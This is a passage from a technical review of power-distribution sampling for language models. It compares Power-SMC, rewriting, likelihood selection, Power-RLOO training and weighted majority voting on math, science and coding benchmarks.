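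They also ran the rewriting method for 400 steps. As α increased, the method accepted almost only more probable versions and got stuck. This is weaker evidence, because an exact sampler would also rarely leave a very probable text if the target distribution were concentrated on it.

Azizi and colleagues had reported that Power-SMC keeps its outputs varied. With 16 attempts per problem, both it and rewriting solved about 98% of MATH500 problems at least once. That is compatible with the texts in one run sharing a few beginnings, because each attempt was a separate run, and different runs can produce different beginnings. The similar success rates don't show that either method reaches the power distribution.

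To test their explanation, Talwar and colleagues wrote a much simpler decoder. It grows 16 texts at low temperature, and every 64 tokens it keeps the four most probable and copies them to replace the others. It makes no attempt to match the power distribution. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, in percent:

| Method | First report | Zhou and colleagues | Talwar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
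| Base model | 49.8 | 35.9 | 39.0 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| Rewriting from random positions | 70.6 | 67.4 | – |
| Rollouts | 70.8 | 70.4 | – |
| Power-SMC | 71.5 | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| Rewriting from decision points | – | 71.9 | – |
| Simple selection by likelihood | – | – | 70.0 |

The base model's score varies by 14 points between papers, but the low-temperature scores agree to within a point, so gains over low temperature are more reliable than gains over the base model. In the tests by Talwar and colleagues, Power-SMC scored 7.5 points higher than low-temperature sampling, and simple selection accounted for 6.9 of those points.

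Selection did less well on GPQA, where it scored two to three points below low-temperature sampling with all three models tested. Power-SMC did not help much either, scoring 0.5 and 0.7 points above low temperature with two models and 1.4 points below with the third. The evidence that likelihood selection is the whole explanation therefore comes mainly from mathematics.

Zhou and colleagues also compared their sampler with likelihood selection, which generates complete texts and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Both methods used about the same number of tokens. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, their sampler solved 78.8% of the problems, while selection solved 75.7% from ordinary samples and 74.4% from low-temperature ones. On HumanEval, selection from low-temperature samples solved slightly more, 61.0% against 58.9%. Across two models and three tests, their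 sampler beat the better form of selection in five of six cases, by 0.2 to 3.1 points.

These gains suggest that rewriting has a benefit beyond that of choosing among finished texts. But selection can also happen during generation. In the tests by Talwar and colleagues, selecting every 64 tokens with the base model solved 70.0% of the problems, while choosing among 16 finished texts solved 67.2% by average log-probability and 62.6% by total log-probability. Nobody has yet compared rewriting from decision points with selection every 64 tokens.

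### Training a model to match the target

If the samplers miss the power distribution, their results can't show whether it is a good target. Talwar and colleagues therefore trained models to match it directly. Their method, Power-RLOO, uses reinforcement learning to minimise

E_π[log π(y) − α log p(y)],

where π is the model in training. This equals the KL divergence from π to the power distribution minus a constant, so a falling loss means that the model is getting closer to the target.

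The trained model always runs at temperature 1/α, so before training it is identical to low-temperature sampling. It only has to learn the look-ahead factor ζ. Comparing the trained model with low-temperature sampling is therefore the most direct test of look-ahead in this literature.

| Model and test | Low temperature | Power-SMC | Trained to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
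| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | 35.1 | 35.8 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 43.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 29.4 | 28.0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base), MATH500 | 63.1 | 70.6 | very short answers |

Training helped the Qwen instruct model on both tests. It helped Phi a little on mathematics, though less than Power-SMC did, and made no difference on science. The Qwen base model's answers shrank until they were too short to be useful, and Talwar and colleagues report no score for it.

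The power distribution itself can produce such a collapse. A bare answer has few tokens, so it can be far more probable than any one full solution. With α = 4, it can then outweigh all the full solutions together, just as the repetitive text outweighed the natural ones in the earlier example. Power-SMC avoids this only because it is unlikely to generate the bare answer. Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction training may protect a model by making such short answers extremely rare.

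The training could also cause part of the collapse. The loss strongly penalises producing texts that are improbable under the target but hardly penalises leaving out probable ones, so training can settle on one narrow group of texts.

Another attempt to train the sharpening into a model went better. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) used on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own texts and learns from a teacher's probabilities for each token. With one answer per problem, the trained model achieved 94% of the gain on MATH500 that a sampler with 16 candidates gave the untrained model. So training towards the power distribution doesn't always end in collapse. But the accuracy doesn't show how closely the trained model matches that distribution, and a partial match may be better if the exact distribution favours answers that are too short.

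Milder sharpening may also be more useful. After Talwar and colleagues trained the Qwen instruct model with α = 1.5, it solved more MATH500 problems at least once in many attempts than before. Larger values of α reduced this number.

### More correct solutions, worse majority votes

Majority voting, a common way to use several samples, takes the most frequent final answer. It needs no look-ahead and is a strong competitor to power sampling. In tests by Ji and colleagues, a vote among 16 ordinary samples solved 78.9% of MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 75.8% for their power sampler. The power sampler scored higher in the other eight combinations of base model and test.

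Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that combining sharpening with voting often makes answers worse, even though sharpening should give the vote better solutions to count. They drew eight solutions per problem from each of three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, then compared an equal vote with one that weighted each solution by p(y)³. That weight turns samples from the base model into an estimate of the power distribution with α = 4. For programming tasks, where solutions have no short final answer to count, they chose the program most similar to the others.

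The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine combinations of model and test. The largest drop was 18.5 points, from 34.1% to 15.7%, for Nemotron-4B on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. The two improvements, of 1.8 and 1.4 points, were both on programming.

Yang and colleagues explain this with a small example. Three different solutions, C1, C2 and C3, reach the correct answer, and one solution, W1, reaches a wrong answer. W1 is more probable than any one of the correct solutions but less probable than the three together. Suppose that each correct solution has a probability of 10% and W1 has 14%, while the remaining 56% belongs to 56 solutions that all give different wrong answers. These are the totals before and after sharpening with α = 4:

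| | Base model | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (C1, C2 and C3) | 30% | 44% |
| Wrong answer from W1 | 14% | 56% |
| All other answers | 56% | below 0.1% |

A single sample is now more likely to be correct, because sharpening has removed the many improbable wrong answers. But a majority vote changes from right to wrong. Sharpening raises each solution's probability to a power before the vote combines solutions with the same answer, so an answer reached by several solutions becomes less likely relative to an answer reached by one very probable solution.

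One of their measured cases, which appears to be Ministral-8B on the same mathematics problems, shows the same pattern. The weight on correct solutions rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer's average lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 13.2 points to −7.2, and the vote's accuracy fell from 50.2% to 46.4%.

These figures also show that the weighting was extreme. If the correct answer has 46.4% of the weight on average and trails by 7.2 points, the strongest wrong answer has 53.6%, with none left for any other answer. On most problems, one of the eight solutions must have had nearly all the weight. This is expected, since a difference of 2 in log-probability changes the weight by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. The weighted vote was therefore close to picking the most probable of eight solutions, which would be expected to do worse than a real vote. The experiment doesn't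 measure how well a vote among eight fresh samples from the power distribution would do.

Yang and colleagues compared fresh sampling with weighting in a separate test on 1,118 questions, and the two methods gave the same answer 99.55% of the time. But both used texts from Power-SMC, so the test doesn't cover weighted samples from the base model.

The same α also sharpens some problems far more than others. For α close to 1, the KL divergence from the base model is about

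(α − 1)²/2 × the variance of log p(y).

A problem whose solutions vary widely in probability therefore gets a much stronger tilt than one whose solutions are about equally probable. Yang and colleagues remove the damage by weighting solutions by their rank in probability, with no extra weight for being near the very top. Compared with the equal vote, this improved five of the nine results by at most 1.5 points, left one unchanged and lowered three by at most one point.

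### How much of the gain comes from looking ahead

The rollout method looks ahead by estimating ζ before it commits to a block, while Power-SMC only reweights text it has already sampled. In reruns by Zhou and colleagues across five models and four tests, each method scored higher in ten of the twenty cases. Explicit look-ahead brought no overall benefit here, and the rollout method took nearly twice as long.

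That is evidence against looking ahead with eight rollouts, whose average mostly reflects the best of them, but it is weaker evidence about the exact factor ζ. The best evidence for ζ is that the trained Qwen instruct model beat low-temperature sampling by 3.0 points on MATH500 and 5.9 on GPQA. The GPQA gain is about 12 questions out of 198, from a single training run, and Phi showed no such gain on the same questions.

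A weaker form of the look-ahead explanation fits the results better. Rewriting, Power-SMC and simple selection all generate text past a choice, then use the probability of that continuation to decide whether to keep the choice. On mathematics, all three clearly beat low-temperature sampling, which never revises a token. More rewriting at points where the solution could change direction also helped. None of this requires the decoder to match the power distribution.

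These experiments also do not show that accurate values would help little with a better reward. The reward here is the text's log-probability, and for a base model, the texts that maximise it can be bare answers with no reasoning. A decoder with perfect values for that reward would find those texts more reliably. Separating the effect of accurate values from the effect of the reward would take an experiment like Power-RLOO with a checker's verdict as the reward, so that the trained correction predicts whether a solution will be right.
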